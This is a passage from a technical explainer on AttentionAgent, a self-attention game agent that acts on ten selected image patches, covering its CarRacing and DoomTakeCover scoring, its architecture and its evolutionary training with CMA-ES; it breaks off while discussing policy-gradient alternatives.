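# Self-attention agents that act on a few selected image patches

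## The two games and the idea of acting on a small part of the image

Patch-selecting self-attention agents are game-playing programs that divide each video frame into small squares, or patches, rank them by importance, and use only the top few to choose the next move. The best-known is AttentionAgent, which Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) presented in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. It plays CarRacing, a driving game, and DoomTakeCover, a fireball-dodging task built on the shooter Doom. Only 10 of the 529 patches in each frame reach the small network that picks the action. Tang and colleagues claim that an agent built this way can play well with very few parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and that it keeps playing when irrelevant parts of the image change. They also claim that a person can tell what the agent is responding to by looking at the selected patches.

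### Learning to act from pixels

AttentionAgent belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, and returns an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then advances one step and returns a reward, a number that may be negative. An episode is one run of this loop, from the start of a game to its end.

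The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training is a search for a policy that collects a high total reward. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximize as the expected value of the return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The published scores of the two games are simpler than this: they add up the rewards of an episode with no discount.

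A single image rarely contains everything the agent needs. For example, a still picture of a fireball does not show which way it is moving. One common remedy is to give the agent the last few frames together. Another, which AttentionAgent uses, is a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next.

A colour frame of 96 by 96 pixels is a list of 27,648 numbers, most of which have little bearing on where the car should go. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car in a city. Its camera picks up the traffic lights and pedestrians that matter for navigation, along with irrelevant details like the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside trees.

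Ordinary training does not separate scenery from the parts of the image that matter to the task. It changes the network's weights in whatever direction raises the reward, and relying on scenery that looks the same in every training episode cannot lower the reward. In the standard CarRacing game, for example, the grass is always the same green. Suppose that the green pixels add a fixed amount to the steering output. During training, the other weights adjust to that amount and the car drives well. If someone then changes the shade of the grass, the amount changes and the car steers wrongly, although the road is where it was. Echchahed and Castro describe this kind of fragility as a general weakness of networks that map pixels directly to actions. They write that as environments grow more complex, such networks generalize progressively worse, even to minor changes.

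Compressing images can also make an agent depend on scenery. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, built an agent called World Model, whose first component compresses each frame into a short code. They trained this component on frames from 10,000 episodes of random play, solely so that a decoder could rebuild each frame from its code, and did not use the game's reward. The code therefore has to record whatever fills the frame, including large areas of grass and walls. Tang and colleagues think such a code probably misleads the controller (the part of the agent that chooses the action) once the scenery changes.

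### CarRacing

CarRacing shows a small red car from above, on a closed track that the program generates afresh for every episode. The agent sets three continuous values at each step: steering, from full left to full right, acceleration and braking. The track consists of $n$ tiles. Every step costs 0.1 points, and the first visit to each tile earns $1000/n$ points, so that a complete lap is worth 1,000 points on any track, long or short. An episode ends when the car has visited every tile or when 1,000 steps have passed. For a car that has visited $v$ tiles in $t$ steps, the score is therefore

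$$\text{score} = 1000\,\frac{v}{n} - 0.1\,t.$$

A full lap in 860 steps earns 1000 − 86 = 914. A car that reaches no tile for 1,000 steps gets −100.

The game counts as solved when an agent averages more than 900 over 100 consecutive test episodes. A car that visits its last tile on the last permitted step scores exactly 900, so an episode that runs to the time limit with the lap unfinished scores less. A car that goes round quickly but misses 1% of the tiles keeps losing 0.1 per step until it returns to them, and if it never does, it ends on 990 − 100 = 890. Speed matters much less than visiting every tile, since finishing a complete lap 100 steps sooner adds only 10 points.

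A few crashes can also pull an agent's average over 100 episodes below the required 900. An agent that scored 914 on every clean lap and 300 whenever it crashed would average about 902 with two crashes and pass, but about 896 with three and fail. This explains how the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the official description of the game, can describe it as the easiest control task to learn from pixels while Tang and colleagues call it challenging. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that it is not hard to train an agent that wobbles around the track for a mediocre score, but an average of 900 leaves room for very few mistakes. They knew of no earlier agent that had reached it.

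The official description covers a later version of the game (v3) than the one used in the 2020 experiments (v0), and it includes a rule that Tang and colleagues do not mention. If the car strays far off the track, it receives −100 for that step and the episode ends. The version history lists no change to this rule, so it probably applied in 2020 too, which would make scores below −100 possible. An idle car may finish a few points above −100 because the tile it starts on already counts as visited. Later versions also offer a setting that changes the colours of the track and background at every reset. Version v0 had no such setting, so an agent trained on it saw only one colour scheme.

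### DoomTakeCover

The second game runs on VizDoom, a research platform on which programs play Doom from the screen image. The player sees a rectangular room in first person. According to the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player starts at the middle of one long wall, and a couple of monsters appear at random places along the opposite wall and throw fireballs. More monsters arrive over time. The player cannot shoot back. At each step the agent moves left or right or stays still, and it earns one point for every step it survives.

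The score is thus survival time. In the version that Ha and Schmidhuber used, and later Tang and colleagues, an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and the task counts as solved when the average score over 100 episodes is above 750. Ha and Schmidhuber found that an agent making random moves survives about 210 steps on average.

Scores in this game vary widely from one episode to the next. Even for agents that solve it, the standard deviation is around half of the average or more. Tang and colleagues suggest that the game's design causes this, but report no test of the explanation. Some fireballs approach from outside the field of view, and the player can step into one of them while dodging another that is on the screen. Survival times would vary to some extent anyway. If an agent had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at every step, and the game had no time limit, it would last 1,000 steps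 on average with a standard deviation of almost 1,000. An average over 100 episodes is therefore much less precise here than in CarRacing, and a gap of 50 steps between two agents may be due to chance.

### Blindness as a design principle

The idea of withholding most of the image from the agent comes from the psychology of inattentional blindness, which is the failure to notice something in plain sight while paying attention to something else. The web edition of Tang, Nguyen and Ha's *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) cites the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock for the claim, which it calls radical, that there is no conscious perception of the visual world without attention to it. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) treat such blindness, normally considered a defect, as a possible advantage, because an agent can't be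 confused by details it is unable to take in.

The analogy with human attention is loose. Neuroscientific accounts of attention usually include a top-down signal, through which the current task directs what a person notices. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their model is bottom-up. It ranks the patches from the current image alone, with no feedback from the controller.

Tang and colleagues review earlier uses of visual attention in reinforcement learning. Some networks learned to choose where to look as an action, and so took in a scene through a series of glimpses. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues' 2014 paper on recurrent models of visual attention is a well-known example. Other agents used soft attention, which gives every region of the image a weight and passes on the weighted mixture. Alexander Mott and colleagues built one for Atari games in 2019. The closest design to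 AttentionAgent came from Jinyoung Choi and colleagues in 2017. Its controller received the features of image patches, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the controller's input grows with the number of patches. With soft weighting, a region with a small weight also still contributes a little to the result.

AttentionAgent instead uses hard attention. It keeps only the K most important patches, with K set to 10, and the controller receives nothing about the others. Ivan Sorokin and colleagues had already put both soft and hard attention into an Atari-playing network in 2015, but their hard attention relied on random sampling and needed separate training. Tang and colleagues' contribution in 2020 was to combine a simple self-attention ranking with a fixed cut to K patches, in an agent whose parts all train together. Sorting the patches and discarding most of them provides very little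 gradient information for the usual training methods, so they used evolution.

Only the controller is restricted to the ten selected patches. The module that ranks the patches still processes all 529, so a change in the scenery can affect the action if it changes which patches rank in the top ten.

### The comparison agents

Tang and colleagues compare AttentionAgent with four other agents. Ha and Schmidhuber's World Model combines the image compressor with a recurrent network that predicts the next code, and a small evolved controller chooses the action from the outputs of both. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) kept this architecture but trained all of it at once with a genetic algorithm (GA), which adds random noise to the parameters and keeps the better performers. The image compressor was therefore also trained on the game's reward.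 This GA fell short on DoomTakeCover, and in 2020 Risi and Stanley extended it with Deep Innovation Protection (DIP), which adds an objective that preserves diversity among the candidates. Their 2019 paper gives the tile reward in CarRacing as 100/N, evidently a misprint for 1000/N, since no car could otherwise score 900.

The fourth, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a standard gradient-based method and represents conventional deep reinforcement learning. According to the web edition, Tang and colleagues found hardly any published work that had solved CarRacing, searched online forums and GitHub, and based their baseline on the better of two PPO programs they found there. Both programs had altered the reward during training to help the agent get started, and neither averaged 900 under the game's own scoring. The PPO figures therefore show what one publicly posted program achieved, which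 may be well short of what the method can do.

Only World Model has scores on both games. The GA and PPO appear only in the CarRacing comparison, and DIP appears only in the DoomTakeCover comparison.

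## How the agent turns an image into ten positions and an action

AttentionAgent takes every frame through the same seven steps, from the raw image to an action. Tang and colleagues used the same sizes for both games, apart from the number of outputs:

| Step | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resize the frame | colour image, values from 0 to 1 | 96 × 96 × 3 |
| Cut it into patches | one row of numbers per patch | 529 × 147 |
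| Compute keys and queries | two short vectors per patch | 529 × 4 each |
| Compare all patches with one another | attention matrix | 529 × 529 |
| Add up each column | one importance value per patch | 529 |
| Keep the top ten | positions of the patches | 10 × 2 |
| Run the controller | action | 3 numbers in CarRacing |

### Cutting up the image

The agent first resizes the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and divides every colour value by 255, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. A window of 7 by 7 pixels then slides over the image in steps of 4 pixels (the stride), and the agent copies out one patch at each stop. The window makes

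$$\left\lfloor \frac{96-7}{4} + 1 \right\rfloor = 23$$

stops in each direction, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. A patch has 49 pixels with three colour values each, and the agent writes these out as a row of 147 numbers.

Because the stride is smaller than the window, neighbouring patches share a strip 3 pixels wide, and almost half of the pixels lie in four patches at once. A fireball or a stretch of road border can therefore appear in several patches, and the ten the agent keeps may cover only two or three separate things. Ten patches cover at most 490 pixels, about 5% of the image.

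Working with patches instead of single pixels keeps the computation manageable. The next step compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. With 529 patches, there are about 280,000 comparisons per frame. With a window and stride of 1, each pixel would be its own patch and there would be about 85 million.

The stride also limits how precisely the agent can locate something. Reducing it from 4 to 2 would halve the spacing between patches, but would produce 2,025 patches and require nearly 15 times as many comparisons. The window size determines how much of the scene one patch can contain. A 7 by 7 patch can hold a piece of road with grass beside it, which is less ambiguous than a single grey pixel.

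### How the patches vote

Self-attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It computes how strongly each element of a set relates to every other element. In a language model the elements are pieces of text, and in this agent they are image patches.

For each patch the agent computes two vectors of four numbers, a key and a query, by multiplying the patch's 147 numbers by two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$. If $X$ is the table of all patches, with 529 rows and 147 columns, the attention matrix is

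$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{147}}\right).$$

Before the softmax, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is a score, $s_{ij}$. To get it, one multiplies the key of patch $i$ by the query of patch $j$, number by number, adds up the four products, and divides by $\sqrt{147}$, which is about 12.1. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

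$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{529} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it splits among all the patches, itself included. Row $i$ holds the shares that patch $i$ gives out, and column $j$ holds the shares that patch $j$ receives. The importance of patch $j$ is the total of its column:

$$\text{importance}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}.$$

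There are 529 votes in all, so the average importance is 1.

In the main text of the web edition, Tang and colleagues write that they take this sum along the columns, but in a figure caption they write that they take it along the rows. The importance scores must be the column totals, because the softmax makes every row add up to 1, so row totals would give all 529 patches the same importance.

An example with four patches shows the arithmetic. Three contain grass, and the fourth contains a piece of the road border. For simplicity, each key and query is a single number, and the example omits the division by $\sqrt{147}$. Each grass patch has a key of 1 and a query of 0. The border patch has a key of 0.5 and a query of 2.

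A grass patch scores each grass patch at 1 × 0 = 0 and the border patch at 1 × 2 = 2. The exponentials of these four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 10.39, so the border patch receives 7.39/10.39 = 0.711 of the grass patch's vote. The border patch scores each grass patch at 0 and itself at 0.5 × 2 = 1. The exponentials are then 1, 1, 1 and 2.72, so 0.475 of the border patch's vote goes to itself.

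| Vote cast by | to grass 1 | to grass 2 | to grass 3 | to border | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 1 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 | 1 |
| Grass 2 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 | 1 |
| Grass 3 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 | 1 |
| Border | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 1 |
| **Importance** | **0.46** | **0.46** | **0.46** | **2.61** | **4** |

The border patch collects about 2.61 of the 4 votes and each grass patch about 0.46, so an agent that kept only one patch would keep the border. About 2.13 of the border's 2.61 votes come from the grass patches. A patch's importance therefore depends on the rest of the image, and a different background can change which patches the agent keeps even if the road is the same.

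In this formula, the key determines how a patch votes, and the query determines how many votes it receives. Most accounts of the Transformer use the two words the other way round, but the difference is only in naming, because the two matrices have the same shape and are both learned during training.

When all the scores are close to zero, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the importance simplifies to

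$$\text{importance}_j \approx 1 + \frac{\bar{k} \cdot (q_j - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{147}},$$

where $q_j$ is the query of patch $j$, and $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the average key and query over the whole image. In that case the vote amounts to checking how well each patch's query matches the average key. Without the division by $\sqrt{147}$, the approximation gives 2.31 for the border and 0.56 for the grass in the example above, which is fairly close to the exact values. Training may push the scores well outside the range where it holds. It does make clear, though, that whatever fills most of the image has the most influence on the ranking.

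### Scaling, biases and the small number of weights

The agent divides the scores by $\sqrt{147}$ because sums of products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and large scores would give nearly all of a patch's vote to a single recipient. The standard Transformer divides by the square root of the key's length, which would be 2 here. The larger divisor makes the votes more even for the same weights, but training can undo this by increasing the weights.

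The formula omits the bias terms of the key and query layers, which Tang and colleagues note in their parameter counts. These terms are learned constants that each layer adds to its output. The formula implies that only the key bias can affect the votes. The query bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, and a softmax gives the same result when all its inputs change by the same amount. The key bias gives all 529 voters the same added preference for certain queries, whatever the voters contain.

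Tang and colleagues regard self-attention as a form of indirect encoding. In neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by evolutionary methods, this term refers to a small set of evolved numbers or rules that generates a much larger network. In AttentionAgent, fewer than 1,200 learned numbers generate all 280,000 entries of the attention matrix again for every frame. The number of weights does not depend on the number of patches, so a finer stride would require more computation but add no weights to this part of the agent. However, the agent can only produce attention patterns that arise from comparing vectors of four numbers. Two patches that look different to a person but have the same key and query are interchangeable in the vote.

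### Parts of the Transformer that the agent lacks

In a Transformer, each element has a third vector, called its value. The layer outputs averages of these values, weighted by the attention matrix. AttentionAgent has no values and uses the matrix only for its column totals, so the later stages of the agent do not receive the contents of the patches.

A Transformer also usually has several attention heads, each with its own keys, queries and attention matrix. AttentionAgent has only one head, so it produces a single ranking. In DoomTakeCover, for example, patches showing fireballs and patches showing walls are ranked together for the same ten places.

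The agent's self-attention also lacks positional encoding, the extra numbers a Transformer uses to record each element's position. Without them, the ranking depends only on the patches' contents. Two patches with identical pixels get the same importance wherever they are in the image, and shuffling all the patches would not change the importance of any of them. The selection therefore cannot favour a particular location, such as the area just ahead of the car.

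Tang and colleagues also dropped layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a Transformer. They attribute their simple design to the use of evolution, which does not need the features that help gradient-based training. They do not compare the agent with a version that includes the omitted parts, so their results do not show whether any of those parts would have improved it.

The Atari agent in Mott, Zoran and colleagues' *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* uses top-down attention, sending a sequence of queries to its view of the game. Each query returns a weighted mixture of information from different locations. The mixture does not by itself record where that information came from, so the agent also uses a fixed set of spatial patterns that encode location. Tang and colleagues cite these patterns as an example of the careful engineering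 that earlier attention agents needed. AttentionAgent does not need them because it passes locations directly to the controller.

### The ten positions

The agent sorts the 529 importance values and keeps the ten highest. For each of the ten patches, it looks up the pixel row and column of the patch's centre and divides both by 91, the largest value a centre can have, so that they lie between 0 and 1. For example, the patch in the twelfth row and sixth column of the 23 by 23 grid has its top left corner 44 pixels down and 20 across. Its centre is at 47 and 23, so its coordinates are about 0.52 and 0.25. Neighbouring patches are about 0.04 apart on this scale.

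The only information the controller receives about the frame is these 20 numbers. It doesn't get colours, the pixels inside the patches, or importance values. A red traffic light and a green one in the same place would give it the same two coordinates, unless the colour difference changed which patches were selected.

The order of the numbers carries some information, because the first two are always the coordinates of the most important patch, the next two are those of the second, and so on. If fireballs reliably outrank walls, for example, a position near the front of the list is more likely to be that of a fireball. The drawback is that the controller's input can jump when the image has hardly changed. Two patches with almost equal importance may switch ranks from one frame to the next, which swaps their coordinates in the input even though neither patch has moved.

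Tang and colleagues also allow the controller to receive features other than positions. They define a general feature function, $f(k)$, which takes the index $k$ of a selected patch and returns whatever the designer chooses to give the controller. It could return a histogram, which counts how many of the patch's pixels fall into each of $b$ ranges of brightness or colour. With eight ranges, ten patches would give the controller 80 numbers, probably enough to tell a bright fireball from a dull wall. The function could also return the output of convolution layers, which apply small filters that respond to local patterns such as edges, with either learned or ready-made weights. These features take a lot of computation, but the agent would need them for only ten of the 529 patches.

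Tang and colleagues chose positions for their simplicity, and concede that positions alone may be inadequate for more complicated tasks. Convolution layers could supply richer features, and can cover an area much larger than the patch they are centred on. Tang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the features can then include global information about the image. But this would also weaken the restriction on what reaches the controller, by bringing back some of the surrounding scenery that the selection had removed.

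The number of patches the agent keeps, K, sets the size of the bottleneck. The controller has 2K inputs, regardless of the number or size of the patches in the image. If K were very small, a few overlapping patches on the same object could take up the whole selection. If K were 529, the agent would pass on every position in every frame, and only their order would change. Tang and colleagues write that K, the patch size and the stride were easy to tune. They publish scores for other values of K only from a test with a random-noise background, so it is unclear how much the choice of ten matters in the ordinary games.

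### From positions to an action

To follow movement from frame to frame, which Tang and Ha compare to a baseball batter keeping track of the ball, the controller uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, with 16 units. Each unit has a memory cell, which the network updates at every step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

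Here $c_t$ holds the 16 memory cells at time $t$, $h_t$ holds the 16 outputs, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The network computes $f_t$, $i_t$, $o_t$ and $g_t$ from the 20 coordinates and its previous outputs. The values of $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine, respectively, how much of the old memory remains, how much of the new content $g_t$ is added, and how much of the memory appears in the output. If a selected patch has moved right since the last frame, the cells can retain a trace of its earlier position, and the output can reflect the movement.

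An independent reproduction for CarRacing, kachayev's *car-racing-attention-agent*, lists the agent's layers and can run the original trained weights. A final layer after the LSTM combines its 16 outputs into three numbers, and a tanh function maps each to a value between −1 and 1. The 2020 paper includes this layer in the 2,483 parameters it lists for the LSTM. Steering in CarRacing ranges from −1 to 1, but acceleration and braking range from 0 to 1, so the program has to convert those two outputs before passing them to the game. Neither the paper nor the list of layers specifies this conversion, or how the outputs become a choice between left, right and staying still in DoomTakeCover.

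Tang and colleagues found it inelegant to supply several recent frames instead, because the number of frames that matter may differ between tasks. They also cite earlier work by Giuseppe Cuccu and colleagues, in which recurrent networks of only 6 to 18 neurons played several Atari games when given a good description of the image.

For CarRacing, the type of memory seems to matter little. kachayev kept the original patch selection fixed and evolved different controllers for it. A plain recurrent network, without the gates of an LSTM, reached a score of about 890 after 111 generations (rounds of evolution). A new LSTM reached 888 after 179. A network with no memory, which received the positions from two successive frames by default, reached about 800 after 37 generations, though its learning was somewhat unstable.

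These figures come from training logs, apparently of single runs, and each is the best result among a generation's 256 candidates. They probably overstate what the same controller would average over 100 new episodes, so small differences between them mean little.

### Why positions are enough

The agent can drive without any information about what is at the ten positions, which surprised Tang and colleagues. They attribute this to evolution training the patch selection and the controller together, as one system. The selection determines what kind of thing the positions refer to, and the controller develops to suit it. For example, if the selected patches nearly always lie on the border of the road, the ten positions trace that border. When the positions further up the image are further to the left, the road bends to the left, and the controller can steer by them without information about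 colour.

The agent learns to select road borders from its final score alone. It scores well only if it selects the right patches and its controller can use their positions.

In kachayev's experiments, either half could be trained separately and recover most of the original performance, provided that the other half came from a working agent. With the original selection fixed, the new LSTM mentioned above seemed to get stuck at 888, short of the original performance. A new selection, trained with the original controller fixed, reached 876 after 10 generations and 903 after 20. Relearning the selection was much faster, but the selection also has fewer than half as many parameters as the LSTM controller, which would make the search easier in any case.

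In another run, kachayev reduced the keys and queries to two numbers each and removed the biases, again with the original controller. The best candidate in the first generation, whose weights were still random, scored 736. After 10 generations the best score was 845. The controller therefore does not need exactly the patches it evolved with, and much of the agent's driving skill must be in the controller. Random weights may score this well because they can often separate road, grass and border, which differ greatly in colour.

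Removing the biases was meant to test whether the selection would become more robust. The published results cover only the ordinary game, and a high score there doesn't show how well the selection would work if the scene changed.

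## Training by evolution, and later ways to train the selection by gradients

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the final result. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. In AttentionAgent this could work for the controller, but not for the key and query weights, because they affect the action only through the sorting of the patches.

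### Why backpropagation stops at the ranking

Suppose that in some frame the tenth most important patch has an importance of 1.84 and is centred at (0.52, 0.25), while the eleventh has an importance of 1.79 and is centred at (0.31, 0.77). A small change to one key weight raises the eleventh patch's importance to 1.80. The agent still selects the same ten patches in the same order, so the controller receives the same 20 numbers. If the weight keeps changing until the eleventh patch's importance reaches 1.85, that patch replaces the tenth, and the last two numbers jump from (0.52, 0.25) to (0.31, 0.77). As the weight varies, the controller's input therefore stays constant except for sudden jumps.

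Backpropagation multiplies the effects along the path from a weight to the action:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{action}}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial\,\text{action}}{\partial\,\text{positions}} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{positions}}{\partial\,\text{importance}} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{importance}}{\partial W_k}.$$

The middle factor is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. The 1,184 parameters of the key and query layers therefore get a gradient of zero, even when they select poor patches. In AttentionAgent, importance affects the controller only through the ranking. An ordinary Transformer avoids this problem because its attention weights multiply the value vectors, so a slightly larger weight slightly changes the output.

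The game is not differentiable either, but this is a smaller obstacle because methods such as PPO don't need its derivative. They randomize the agent's actions and make those that lead to high rewards more likely.

Tang and colleagues also avoided gradient training because it could rule out learnable patch features that involve discrete steps, an option they wanted to keep. They write that any evolution strategy or genetic algorithm could train the agent, and that they chose CMA-ES because it had performed stably on other tasks.

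Evolution can train the patch selection even though the selection changes in steps, because it compares only the total scores of agents that differ noticeably from one another. A change that alters the selection in some of an episode's 1,000 frames will usually alter the score.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) treats an agent as a list of $n$ numbers, here 3,667, and searches for a good list. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over such lists from one generation to the next, with a mean $m$, an overall step size $\sigma$, and a covariance matrix $C$ that determines in which directions the distribution is wide or narrow. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the full procedure.

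A generation begins with a sample of $\lambda$ candidates:

$$x_k = m + \sigma\, y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda.$$

Tang and colleagues used 256 candidates and an initial step size of 0.1, and left the other settings of pycma, a standard program, at their defaults. At the start $C$ is the identity matrix, so every parameter varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Hansen's default formula gives 28 candidates for an agent of this size. He writes that a larger population usually makes the search more robust and less likely to miss better regions, but slows convergence.

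Each candidate then plays the game, and its fitness is its average score over 16 episodes in CarRacing or 5 in DoomTakeCover. With 256 candidates, one generation takes 4,096 CarRacing episodes (up to 4.1 million frames) or 1,280 DoomTakeCover episodes (up to 2.7 million frames). The candidates play independently, so the work divides easily among processor cores, and Tang and colleagues ran it on multicore machines without relying on graphics processors.

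CMA-ES then ranks the candidates and ignores the scores themselves. Beating another candidate by 1 point has the same effect as beating it by 300, so one disastrous candidate cannot distort the update. The new mean is a weighted average of the better half:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} w_i\, x_{i:256},$$

where $x_{i:256}$ is the candidate in place $i$. By default the weights are proportional to $\ln 128.5 - \ln i$. The best candidate then counts for 3.9% of the new mean, the tenth for 2.0%, and the 128th for almost nothing.

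The step size depends on a running sum of the mean's recent moves, which Hansen calls an evolution path, $p_\sigma$. The sum first rescales each move to allow for the shape of $C$. If the moves point in similar directions, the path is long, and the same distance could be covered in fewer, larger steps. If they cancel out, the path is short and the steps are too large. CMA-ES compares the length of the path with the length it would have on average if the ranking were random:

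$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathsf{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0,I) \rVert} - 1\right)\right).$$

The constants $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ set how quickly $\sigma$ reacts.

Finally, CMA-ES updates the covariance matrix. Without the refinement that also uses the worse half of the candidates, the update is

$$C_{\text{new}} = (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{128} w_i\, y_{i:256}\, y_{i:256}^{\mathsf T}.$$

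The last term widens the distribution in the directions of the good candidates. For example, if good candidates tend to combine a larger key weight with a smaller steering weight, later samples will contain that combination more often. The middle term uses a second evolution path, $p_c$, to widen the distribution in the direction the mean has been moving. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ set how much of the old matrix each generation replaces.

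Chance affects the ranking of candidates, especially in DoomTakeCover. Suppose two candidates' true average survival times differ by 100 steps, and each candidate's survival times have a standard deviation of 500. An average over five episodes then has a standard error of about 224, and the worse candidate scores higher about 38% of the time. Averaging over many candidates removes some of this error from the new mean. The error is harder to keep out of the step size. Hansen notes that the path-length rule fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when scores are very noisy.

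### Why the size of the agent matters

A covariance matrix for $n$ parameters has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. That is about 6.7 million for AttentionAgent's 3,667 parameters and about $10^{11}$ for the PPO baseline's 445,955. At 8 bytes per number, the full square matrices would take up about 108 megabytes and 1.6 terabytes, respectively.

Computing time grows at least as fast. Hansen's rule of thumb for a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 processor is that the algorithm's own calculations take roughly $3(n+5)^2 \times 10^{-8}$ seconds per candidate, in addition to the time spent playing. That comes to 0.4 seconds for AttentionAgent and about 100 minutes for a network the size of the PPO baseline. Modern processors are much faster, but the larger network would still take about 15,000 times as long.

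This limit applies to CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix, and other forms of evolution can handle much larger networks. Risi and Stanley's genetic algorithm could evolve all 4.7 million parameters of the World Model architecture because it keeps no such matrix. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved only the World Model's controller, which has 867 parameters.

Even with 3,667 parameters, CMA-ES probably learned little of the covariance matrix. Hansen explains that the matrix degenerates if the learning rates are too high, and his default formulas shrink these rates roughly as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of parameters. For AttentionAgent, the formulas give a learning rate $c_\mu$ of about $10^{-5}$ and a much smaller $c_1$. At that rate, new information would take roughly 100,000 generations to make up 63% of the matrix.

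The 2020 experiments ran for 2,000 generations, according to *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025), which presents a similar agent that selects connected regions of uniform appearance instead of square patches. In that time, new information would replace only about 2% of the covariance matrix. The distribution may have stretched sooner in a few directions, because the evolution path builds up wherever the mean keeps moving the same way. But the search must have relied mostly on moving the mean and adjusting the step size. A simpler strategy without a full covariance matrix might have trained the agent about as well, and it would not have required such a small network. Tang and colleagues do not report a comparison that could settle this.

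### Getting stuck on an early way of selecting

Pinto and Tavares observe that when the selection and the controller are trained together, evolution has difficulty finding a new attention strategy once one is established, because the controller has adapted to the existing one. A large change to the selection then disrupts the controller, even if the new selection would work better with a different controller.

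Suppose one agent selects road borders, has a controller that steers by them, and scores 850. Another selects the red and white markers at the turns, has a controller suited to markers, and would score 920. If either controller receives the other's positions, the car leaves the road and scores 200. Once the mean of the distribution has settled on road borders, most candidates are variations on the first agent. A candidate that switches to markers but keeps the old controller scores 200 and ranks near the bottom. To reach 920, the selection and the controller would have to change in the right way at the same time, which is very unlikely when thousands of parameters vary at random.

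In Pinto and Tavares' CarRacing run, the agent learned early to select the smaller of the grass regions and still did so at generation 1,000, although the way it divided the image into regions kept changing throughout. This fits their explanation, but a strategy might also persist because it is good. They did not test whether a different strategy with its own controller would have scored higher.

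In kachayev's experiments, evolution quickly relearned the selection for a fixed controller. The new selection probably chose the same kind of patches as the old one, since the fixed controller could use their positions, so the result does not show that evolution can switch the selection to a different kind of patch.

Pinto and Tavares suspect that CMA-ES is too greedy for this type of agent and suggest differential evolution instead. That method keeps a population of separate candidates. To challenge one of them, it takes three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, forms the combination

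$$v = a + F\,(b - c),$$

where $F$ is a fixed scaling factor, and mixes some of the numbers in $v$ into the candidate. The result replaces the candidate only if it scores at least as well. Since each candidate competes only with its own challenger, an agent that selects markers could survive and improve alongside others that select road borders.

The suggestion is plausible but untested. Combining agents that use different strategies would often pair one agent's selection with another's controller, and the method would waste many episodes on these mismatches. Hansen acknowledges that CMA-ES can end in a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves) and recommends restarting it with larger populations. Other attention strategies could then become established first, but this would require several complete training runs.

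### Approximate gradients for a hard choice

Evolution gets very little information from each episode. In CarRacing, 4,096 episodes produce a single ranking of 256 candidates. Pinto and Tavares consider a fully differentiable version of their agent an attractive next step because it could learn from much less play. Several general techniques can provide gradients for a choice of K items, but each changes either the controller's input or the meaning of the gradient.

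One technique makes the choice random. The agent draws ten patches one after another, with chances proportional to their importance. If $a_j$ is the importance of patch $j$, the probability of drawing patches $j_1, \dots, j_{10}$ in that order is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{10} \frac{a_{j_i}}{529 - \sum_{l<i} a_{j_l}}.$$

This probability changes smoothly with the key and query weights, even though each draw either includes a patch or leaves it out. For a single choice followed by a return $R$, the policy gradient is

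$$\nabla\, \mathsf{E}[R] = \mathsf{E}[R\, \nabla \log P],$$

and for a whole episode $\log P$ is summed over the frames. Training makes the draws that came before high returns more likely. The controller receives nothing directly from the patches left out, so the selection remains fully hard.

The gradient is correct on average but very noisy, because an episode of 1,000 frames contains 10,000 draws and the score does not show which of them helped.

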